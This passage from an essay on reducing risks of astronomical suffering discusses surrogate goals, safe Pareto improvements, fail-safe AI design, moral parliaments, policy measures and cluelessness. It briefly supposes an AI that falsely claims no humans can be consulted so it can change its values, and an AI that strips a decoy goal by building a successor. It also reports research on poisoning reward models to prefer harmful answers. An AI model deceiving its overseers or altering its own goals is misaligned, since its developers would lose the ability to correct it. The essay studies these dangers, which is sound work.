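| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |

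Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also left answers to ordinary threats almost unchanged and had little or no effect on tests of general ability. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus score much worse on some tests, mainly because the model refused more questions, but it did not hurt GPT-4's scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure because a model that correctly finds no surrogate threat then behaves exactly as it would have without the surrogate goal.

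The models were already old when the results appeared in April 2026. The researchers had fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, two years earlier. GPT-3.5 refused to translate threats so often that the three-step procedure produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The reliable results for that procedure therefore come from different models than the good results for fine-tuning, so the small difference between the two methods means little.

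A more important limitation is that no threatener took part. The experiment shows that developers can make a model treat two threats alike, but not that a real threatener would believe this and choose the harmless one. The model's only options were also to give in or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that later studies could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

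### How surrogate goals could go wrong

Surrogate goals could make threats more frequent even if burning money and hurting animals are equally expensive for Alice. Some people who would never hurt an animal would be willing to burn money, and cruelty may be illegal where burning money is not. With the numbers above, Bob still gains overall unless threats become almost 13 times as frequent, because each one leaves him 6 worse off on average instead of 76. He can reduce the problem by choosing a surrogate harm that would cause the threatener as much guilt and risk of punishment as hurting animals.

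Alice might still threaten the animals, since she is indifferent between the two threats if they work equally well. Bob could make the agent slightly less likely to give in to threats against the animals. If it gave in to those 29 percent of the time instead of 30, Alice would gain 2.25 on average by threatening the animals and 2.5 by threatening to burn money. Bob could also make the threat to burn money slightly cheaper for her to carry out. If burning 4.9 worked as well as hurting the animals, she would gain 2.57 on average. A larger discount might persuade a threatener who doubts that the agent cares about burnt money to make that threat instead.

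These adjustments help only if Alice pays attention to the surrogate goal. If she ignores it or has never heard of it, an agent that resists threats against the animals more strongly will cause more of those threats to fail, and the animals will suffer more often. A surrogate goal also cannot divert someone who enjoys Bob's distress or wants the animals to suffer, because burning money would not satisfy that desire.

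Third parties complicate the exchange further. Suppose Carol also loves animals and would help Bob resist if Alice threatened them, but does not care about Alice's money. Alice would then find the surrogate threat easier to make, because Bob would face it alone. Bob's agent would have to work out what Carol would have done and respond as if she had done it to keep the two threats equivalent. Similar problems arise when the victim has more options than giving in or refusing. A business owner could answer a negative advertising campaign with a positive one, but Oesterheld and colleagues note that the matching response to burnt money is unclear.

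An SPI can also harm outsiders while benefiting everyone who takes part. For example, two dictators who settle their disputes by drawing lots may have more resources left to oppress their subjects. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the theory to improvements judged by preferences other than the players' own. In principle, these preferences could reflect outsiders' interests, but someone with power over the players would still have to insist that those interests count.

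### Why agents might not make these commitments unprompted

In the research agenda that the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, DiGiovanni thinks that very capable AI systems will probably find and use SPIs without help, since they benefit everyone involved. He doubts that this is certain enough to rely on, because early systems or their developers could rule SPIs out by mistake.

One obstacle is that an agent expecting to use an SPI may demand more than it otherwise would, much as insurance can encourage carelessness. In the earlier dispute over 100, demanding 60 was better than demanding 40 only if the other side was more than 20 percent likely to accept 40 or less. If a clash leads to a lottery worth 50 instead of a war worth 35, demanding 60 is always better. Others can foresee these higher demands and refuse to take part.

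To reassure them, the agent could promise to make the same demand whether or not the other party takes part. But this promise may be too weak. Suppose the agent demands 60 from everyone because it expects most others to use the SPI, but would have demanded only 50 from a party it knew would not use it. Demanding 60 keeps the promise, but makes a real war with a party that stays out more likely than demanding 50 would. A stricter promise would be to demand from such a party only what the agent would have demanded if it had known that the party would not take part. DiGiovanni considers it an open question which promise other agents would require.

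The order of commitments may matter for the same reason. If Bob's agent adopts its surrogate goal first, it will care about the threats it might provoke and choose its demands cautiously. If Bob sets the demands first, knowing that threats will later target something he does not mind losing, he can be reckless. Alice might then refuse to treat the surrogate goal as genuine. Surrogate goals may therefore work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

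A rule that forbids an AI system to change its values without human approval could also block surrogate goals. Developers might sensibly impose this rule to keep the system under control, but if a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to consult humans. The exception would need careful wording, since a system that wanted more freedom might have a motive to claim falsely that nobody was available, or that some other change of values was a surrogate goal.

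The agenda also includes tests of whether current models make these mistakes. Researchers would check whether a model recommends irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, overlooks an SPI when one would clearly help, or misunderstands the idea after reading an explanation. They would start with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents. DiGiovanni's informal impression is that current models have mostly been poor at reasoning about these concepts, even when given a lot of background material.

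By the summer of 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk had posted a brief report on its first evaluations, which tested whether models would make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs. DiGiovanni (2026) followed with *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, which outlines the next steps and gives a rough account of which responses count as clearly bad. He expects that clear failures may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and he does not know how well results from present models will predict how future ones behave. For now, the evaluations are therefore more useful for finding specific mistakes that developers could correct than for estimating how likely future systems are to miss opportunities to use SPIs.

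## Precautions that people with different views of the future can accept

Safe Pareto improvements limit the damage when bargaining fails. They do not help if a programming mistake turns an AI against everyone, or if settlers leave for other galaxies before anyone has considered who might suffer there. To guard against these dangers, Anna and Ben could look for precautions that neither would want to block.

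An acceptable precaution must lower the chance of extreme suffering, take little from people with other moral views, and make sense without relying on any one contested theory. A ban on creating digital minds in constant agony would qualify, because it protects the victims Ben worries about and leaves Anna nearly all the happy lives she wants. Utilitarians, contractualists and people with no theory at all can support it. A ban on space settlement would fail, because Anna would lose most of what she hopes for. A campaign to persuade everyone to adopt Ben's exchange rate would also fail, because it appeals only to people who already find his view plausible.

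### A parliament of moral views

Many people lean towards Anna's view without being sure that Ben is wrong. They can apply the test to their own uncertainty by imagining a *moral parliament*, an idea Nick Bostrom outlined in 2009. Each moral view gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be right. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person acts on the result.

Suppose someone gives Anna's view a 60 percent chance and Ben's 40 percent, and has $100 to donate. Under majority rule, Anna's delegates would spend it all on humanity's survival. To give the minority some weight, the delegates can bargain as if a lottery would otherwise decide, with a 60 percent chance that Anna's side controls all the money and a 40 percent chance that Ben's does. Suppose $80 would do 95 percent as much for survival as $100, and $20 would do 60 percent as much to prevent extreme suffering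 as $100, because donors fund the best projects first. If they split the money 80 to 20, Anna's delegates get 95 percent of what they could achieve with all of it, compared with an average of 60 percent under the lottery. Ben's delegates get 60 percent, compared with an average of 40 percent.

A parliament also limits the influence of extreme views. Imagine a future with 100 units of happiness and one of suffering. Someone might be 99 percent sure of Anna's exchange rate of 1 and give a 1 percent chance to a rate of a million. If they average the two scores, weighted by probability, the unlikely view contributes about −10,000 and the likely one about 98, so they reject a future they are almost certain is good. In the parliament, the unlikely view gets only one delegate in a hundred. That delegate can still win safeguards that require little sacrifice from the others by supporting them on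 other issues.

The Center on Long-Term Risk argued in 2016 that reducing suffering should get many votes in such a parliament, and therefore significant resources. This is plausible for safeguards against torture, since delegates for nearly every view oppose torture, but less plausible for large sacrifices that only downside-focused delegates would support. The parliament also has no agreed rules, and imaginary delegates could bluff or threaten one another as real ones can.

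### Fail-safe AI design

AI safety researchers usually try to make the future go well. *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) argues that for a nearly perfect outcome, the right people would have to build the first dominant AI, find a satisfactory description of good values, work out how to give the AI those values, and avoid many hidden errors in how it makes decisions. If these four steps were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of success, the chance that all four would succeed would be only 24 percent.

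Gloor proposed that some researchers should instead work on *fail-safe* measures, which reduce the suffering an AI causes if its makers lose control of it. One example is a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than the main one, that the AI switches to if the main goal fails certain safety checks. The designers would have to agree on the checks despite their different values, and make sure that the AI switched at the right moment.

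Another example is a dummy goal for early experiments. The goal would be easy to program and interesting enough for researchers to measure their progress, but fairly harmless if the system unexpectedly became extremely powerful. Researchers could also concentrate on whichever type of AI would cause the most suffering if it escaped control.

Gloor suspected that an uncontrolled AI with easily satisfied goals might cause more suffering than one with more ambitious goals. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible gives up some paperclips whenever it uses matter for anything else, but an AI that only wants to protect a single paperclip loses nothing by using a whole galaxy for defence, research and detailed simulations, any of which might involve suffering minds. This possibility is a problem for Gloor's own suggestion of a less ambitious backup goal, which would have to limit the resources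 the AI uses as well as what it wants.

Gloor considers fail-safe measures positive or at worst "unobjectionable" from virtually every other moral view. That is fair for research on backup goals, provided the research does not speed up the development of dangerous AI, a risk he warns about. It is less clear for restrictions on a successful AI. In his illustration, an AI devoted to creating happiness might avoid most of the suffering it would cause as a by-product by creating at most 15 percent fewer happy lives. Ben would gladly accept that trade, but Anna might not consider 15 percent of a galaxy's happiness a small loss.

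Some ordinary safety work would serve people with different views of the future. Sotala's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* argues that some work on making superintelligent AI safe also helps to prevent s-risks, and that there may be other safeguards aimed specifically at s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* describes the fail-safe approach as "so far mostly theoretical".

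### Keeping an AI's goals far from the worst outcomes

Suppose developers gave an AI a complete and accurate description of what humans value, which Yudkowsky (2017) calls V in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. He points out that an AI that maximises V is very close in design to one that maximises −V, so a single reversed sign would make the AI pursue the outcomes humans value least. V also specifies which outcome is worst, and threatening to bring about that outcome would be the most effective threat against the AI.

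Yudkowsky proposes keeping an AI's design far from any design that would lead to a fate worse than death. He does not think developers can keep the same distance from ordinary catastrophes, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that could destroy it. They can only try to prevent the errors that would turn one into the other, as engineers do with a calculator that is one sign error away from adding 17 and 17 and getting −34. But most simple goals would lead an AI to kill everyone. To produce something worse, an AI would have to single out particular terrible outcomes, so designers have far fewer designs to avoid.

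One appealing fix is to add a decoy to the AI's goals, a meaningless event that the AI would treat as the worst thing possible, such as a certain string of characters appearing on paper. If the AI's goals were reversed, it would fill the universe with pieces of paper bearing that string. Extortionists would threaten to write the string instead of threatening to hurt anyone, much as they would with a surrogate goal.

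Yudkowsky argues that the AI would remove the decoy. Nobody would write the string if the AI did not mind it, so the AI could best prevent the string from being written by building a successor that did not care about it. He suggests using an event that would happen at least once anyway, and giving it so little weight that the AI makes only a small effort to prevent it.

His preferred solution is to leave the dangerous information out. Early AI systems would do limited tasks and avoid all side effects that their operators had not approved, without learning the whole of V. Any humans who labelled training examples for these systems would give death and fates worse than death the same "bad" label. A reversed AI would then have no reason to prefer torturing people to killing them.

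Researchers at OpenAI once accidentally reversed the goal of a language model they were training to continue passages of text in ways that people rated highly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty that kept the text close to natural language, so training pushed the model towards fluent text with the lowest possible ratings. The researchers had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage was. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. The paper suggests letting any rater stop the process, as a Toyota worker can halt a production line by pulling a cord.

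The accident did little harm, but it illustrates both Yudkowsky's point and a drawback of his solution. If raters had given explicit text and dull text the same low score, the reversed model would have had no more reason to write explicit text than dull text, but a model that worked properly would have had no more reason to avoid it. Similarly, an AI that puts death and torture in the same category may allow torture even when the only alternative is death. Ben should accept this grouping only if he thinks a reversal is a greater danger than the AI allowing torture in such a case. Anna would have to accept that an AI with such limited knowledge of human values could not build her ideal future by itself, though it might help people get there later.

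Yudkowsky's solution is also hard to apply to language models because they learn from vast amounts of human writing, which describes what people dread as well as what they want. A reversal can also happen without a mistake in the code. Developers often use a *reward model*, a network that scores another model's answers. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained reward models to prefer harmful answers using only 1,000 pairs of answers about medicine or finance. The preference for harm carried over to general questions. It did not appear when researchers used 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers to train the model to prefer the politer answer in each pair. Language models trained on the harmful pairs showed a much weaker effect. Developers who want to stay far from the worst outcomes therefore need to check their reward models as well as the systems that people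 use.

### When nearly succeeding is worse than failing

Gloor's *near misses* are cases where people try to give an AI good values and almost succeed. For example, if an AI's goal includes human-like beings and the conditions that are good for them, a programming mistake in specifying those conditions could lead the AI to fill the universe with miserable people. An uncontrolled AI would probably have no goals about sentient beings, so it would cause suffering only as a by-product.

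Suppose an uncontrolled AI would cause 1 unit of suffering on average, a near miss 100, and a well-aligned AI none. Alignment research turns some systems that would have been uncontrolled into well-aligned ones, and others into near misses. With these numbers, the research reduces suffering only if fewer than 1 in 100 of those systems become near misses. If a near miss caused 5 units, the limit would be 1 in 5. Nobody knows the real figures, so people who care only about suffering cannot easily tell whether alignment research in general helps.

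Opposing alignment research would be a poor response. Anna thinks the chance of a flourishing future easily justifies the research, and AI companies would try to align their systems even if everyone else stopped. Gloor recommends solving the problems behind the worst near misses first. Researchers could compare ways of specifying an AI's values by how bad the outcome would be if each failed, and find out whether an AI that lets humans correct it would reduce the danger. Anna has little reason to object, because a method that fails less badly is better for her too, unless it is also much less likely to succeed.

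An AI can also cause terrible suffering while doing exactly what its makers want. Gloor imagines an AI told to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. Some of these new rulers would enjoy hurting others. People with different views of the future could easily accept a ban on torture in every territory, because nearly all the rulers could still do what they liked.

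### Delay, law and other broad measures

Precautions don't have to involve the design of AI. In *How can we reduce s-risks?*, Baumann (2021) lists broad measures that he considers promising. He leaves out any that are likely to cause a backlash, such as trying to stop technological progress altogether. The table covers several of the measures he lists, along with delaying irreversible decisions.

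| Measure | What it might prevent | What others give up | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay irreversible decisions | Reckless settlement, permanent bad rule | Little, if the delay is short | Less careful groups go first |
| Forbid threats | Extortion and the harm from failed threats | A lot, for states that rely on deterrence | Nobody can enforce the law between independent powers |
| Agree on rules for space | Wars over unclaimed territory | Some freedom to expand | Powerful states ignore the rules |
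| Extend moral concern to animals and digital minds | Suffering that people disregard | Cheap products and labour | Backlash, and more beings for extortionists to target |
| Reduce political polarisation | Tribal conflict and dangerous leaders | Little | The reforms do not work |
| Promote suffering-focused ethics | Neglect of extreme suffering | Influence for rival views | Others respond with campaigns of their own |

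Anna should find it easy to accept a delay in settlement. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay. By that estimate, she should accept a century's delay to lower the risk by a hundred-thousandth of a point.

But some permanent decisions protect people. For example, it may be impossible to guarantee minorities a share of resources after the ships leave, and a blanket rule against irreversible decisions would forbid doing so beforehand. Whoever enforced a worldwide delay would also need great power, and Baumann considers a permanent totalitarian regime a plausible source of s-risks. Past totalitarian regimes were temporary and local, but a stable global dictatorship may become possible.

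Baumann thinks that bans on extortion have been fairly successful within societies. He suggests legal research on how such laws could survive radical change and apply to nations, multinational companies and new kinds of actors. United Nations conventions could outlaw using AI to make threats where ordinary law does not apply. He acknowledges that the rule of law might break down in the extreme situations that matter most. The laws would also have to cover all forms of suffering, since a law that protected only people and their property would not stop an extortionist from threatening to harm animals he owns.

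Many states would not accept a ban on every threat, because they believe that the threat of retaliation keeps them safe. They would give up much less under a narrower ban on threatening to torture sentient beings. This ban would leave out most extortion but cover the threats that could cause the most suffering.

Baumann proposes political measures, including voting reform, public service broadcasting, citizens' assemblies and compulsory voting, to reduce polarisation, which makes compromise harder and conflict worse. People with almost any view of the distant future could accept most of these reforms, though they may disagree about them for ordinary political reasons. The reforms' effect on s-risks is very indirect. Limits on malevolent leaders address these risks more directly and also have broad appeal.

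It is harder to say whether moral advocacy is a precaution that people with different views can accept. Many ethical theories support concern for animals, but Baumann warns that a careless campaign could provoke a permanent backlash, and that severe conflict involving altruistic movements could itself cause an s-risk. Promoting suffering-focused ethics is more clearly not such a precaution, because it relies on a contested theory and competes with other views for followers. People may still have good reasons to argue for what they believe, but doing so is not a neutral precaution.

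### Conduct between the hopeful and the fearful

People who hope for a vast future and people who fear one often have to work together. In 2016, the Center on Long-Term Risk urged people worried about suffering to complement efforts to ensure humanity's survival, rather than fight them, by addressing what could go wrong. It reasoned that each group does better working with the other than contending with people who do not care about the long-term future at all.

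In 2019, effective altruist organisations tried to turn this attitude into rules for public writing. *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019) addressed people focused on suffering. The guidelines came from the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), the charity from which the Center on Long-Term Risk grew. They describe three beliefs that are dangerous in combination: that the future will contain more bad than good, that people should maximise expected value from their own narrow perspective whatever others think, and that they should take their explicit beliefs literally and act on them in unconventional ways. Someone who held all three might try to cause human extinction.

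In their guidelines, Vollmer and colleagues recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning that the future could be bad overall. They advised writers who do discuss that possibility to include some of the best opposing arguments, promote compromise, and put vivid descriptions of suffering in context. Vollmer and colleagues also condemned violence and told writers to choose honesty over cooperation if the two conflict.

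Beckstead (2019), who worked at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, gave matching advice to people who hope for a flourishing future in *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*. He asked them to acknowledge that humanity might survive and still have a tragic future, and to state assumptions that others might reject, such as that creating many happy generations is very valuable. He also asked them to discuss ways to limit astronomical harm when their audience is receptive. Five organisations endorsed his guidelines, as did Bostrom, William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Carl Shulman.

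When the Effective Altruism Foundation described the guidelines in its plans for 2020, one reader thought the exchange was lopsided because pessimists had to present arguments against their own values, while optimists only had to mention dangers they should already care about. The Foundation replied that both sets of guidelines recommend discussing moral uncertainty and arguments that matter to the other side, and that balanced writing would make suffering-focused views more convincing.

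Knutsson made a more serious complaint, accusing the organisations of suppressing ideas behind the scenes. The guidelines affected his own work on the world destruction argument. In July 2019, the Open Philanthropy Project awarded the Foundation $1 million, and Beckstead was one of the two people who investigated the grant. Knutsson says he was told, in essence, that he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines. He also says that a director of the Foundation asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of a paper that a journal had already accepted. He does not accuse the Foundation's staff of malice, and says he lacks conclusive evidence for some of his concerns.

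When Knutsson asked whether the grant had depended on the guidelines, the funder said it had nothing to add to its public grant page. The Foundation wrote that it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave this grant as an example. It later published both documents and admitted that it should have done so sooner and sought feedback more systematically. The Center on Long-Term Risk planned to evaluate the guidelines' effects at the end of 2020, but postponed the evaluation by a few months.

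Almost anyone can accept the rules against violence and dishonesty. The advice to say less about whether the future will be bad is much harder to accept for people who think this is the most important question to discuss. Keeping such advice private while one side controls most of the money also makes it hard for readers to know why they rarely see a particular argument. If both sides published their views along with the best objections to them, they would keep most of the benefits and lose less trust.

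### Publicity and dangerous ideas

Vollmer and colleagues suggested sharing risky texts privately among researchers instead of posting them publicly online. Their worry was reasonable, since an idea that is harmless to nearly every reader can still be dangerous if one reader acts on it.

When each person decides alone what to publish, the outcome is biased towards publication, a problem Bostrom and his co-authors call the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose ten researchers know of a dangerous idea that nobody should publish, and each has a 10 percent chance of deciding to publish it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The same arithmetic applies to drastic actions such as sabotage. Researchers can reduce the danger by consulting one another, preferably including people with different moral views, and giving weight to the majority's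 judgement.

Secrecy is easiest to justify for details that would help someone cause harm, such as a workable method of extortion. It is much harder to justify for moral arguments or evidence that a precaution does not work, because people cannot meaningfully accept a precaution if they have never heard the case against it.

### Can anyone know whether a precaution helps?

Some recommended precautions contradict each other. The Effective Altruism Foundation hoped to reduce s-risks by making the future less "multipolar", meaning that fewer independent powers would share control. Baumann suggests distributing technological capabilities so that no single actor could cause an s-risk, though he sees no concrete way to do it. Ten independent powers form 45 pairs that could fight, while a single world power has no rivals. But if that power's ruler is cruel, the victims have nowhere to flee. Concentrating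 power is therefore a good precaution only if war is a greater threat than tyranny.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we can assign probabilities to futures we have thought of, but cannot conceive of many other relevant futures. He calls this *unawareness*. In his view, our intuitions about which action is better cannot account for these futures precisely enough to be trusted. He concludes that people who give weight to all consequences, however distant, cannot say which strategy is best overall.

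Suppose we can estimate only that a fail-safe project's average effect lies between −2 and +5, where doing nothing counts as 0. Choosing the midpoint of 1.5 would favour the project. DiGiovanni denies that we have grounds to choose the midpoint over any other number in the range. On this view, the project is neither better nor worse than doing nothing. That would still be true if a new discovery added 0.1 to the project's benefits, making the range −1.9 to 5.1. By contrast, a known 55 percent chance of helping and 45 percent chance of harming would favour going ahead.

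If DiGiovanni is right, no precaution can be shown to pass the test. Broad agreement would not help, because Anna and Ben could both overlook the same consequence. DiGiovanni later set out the argument as three premises in *Cluelessness* and invited criticism.

One reply to DiGiovanni is that he has no clear way to decide when our understanding is too crude for a best guess. People choose careers and medical treatments on best guesses, although they cannot foresee all the consequences. DiGiovanni can answer that these choices mostly concern nearby effects and give people some feedback, while nobody will see how a measure to reduce s-risks turns out. Critics also question whether impartial concern requires people to compare every distant consequence. If it does not, people could justify a precaution by the effects they have some reason to predict.

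Researchers can also check whether a measure would help in each of several very different scenarios. More alignment research could reduce suffering if it replaced an uncontrolled AI with a well-aligned one, but increase it if it led to a near miss. A working limit on the resources an AI can use would reduce suffering from both uncontrolled AI and near misses, though it could also stop a benevolent AI from protecting people against a hostile one. Researchers can use this check to rule out plans that depend on one view of the future, but it only partly solves DiGiovanni's problem because they cannot check scenarios nobody has imagined.

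Some reasons for precaution do not depend on forecasting the whole future. *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* defends compassion and effectiveness in reducing suffering as virtues. People may find it more ethical to have these virtues, or want to live in a society where others have them. A developer who creates digital minds without checking whether they are in agony shows a lack of compassion, whatever the long-term consequences. Such reasons can justify taking care with the beings one creates or controls, but they give much less guidance to a donor choosing between research on backup goals and a campaign for voting reform.
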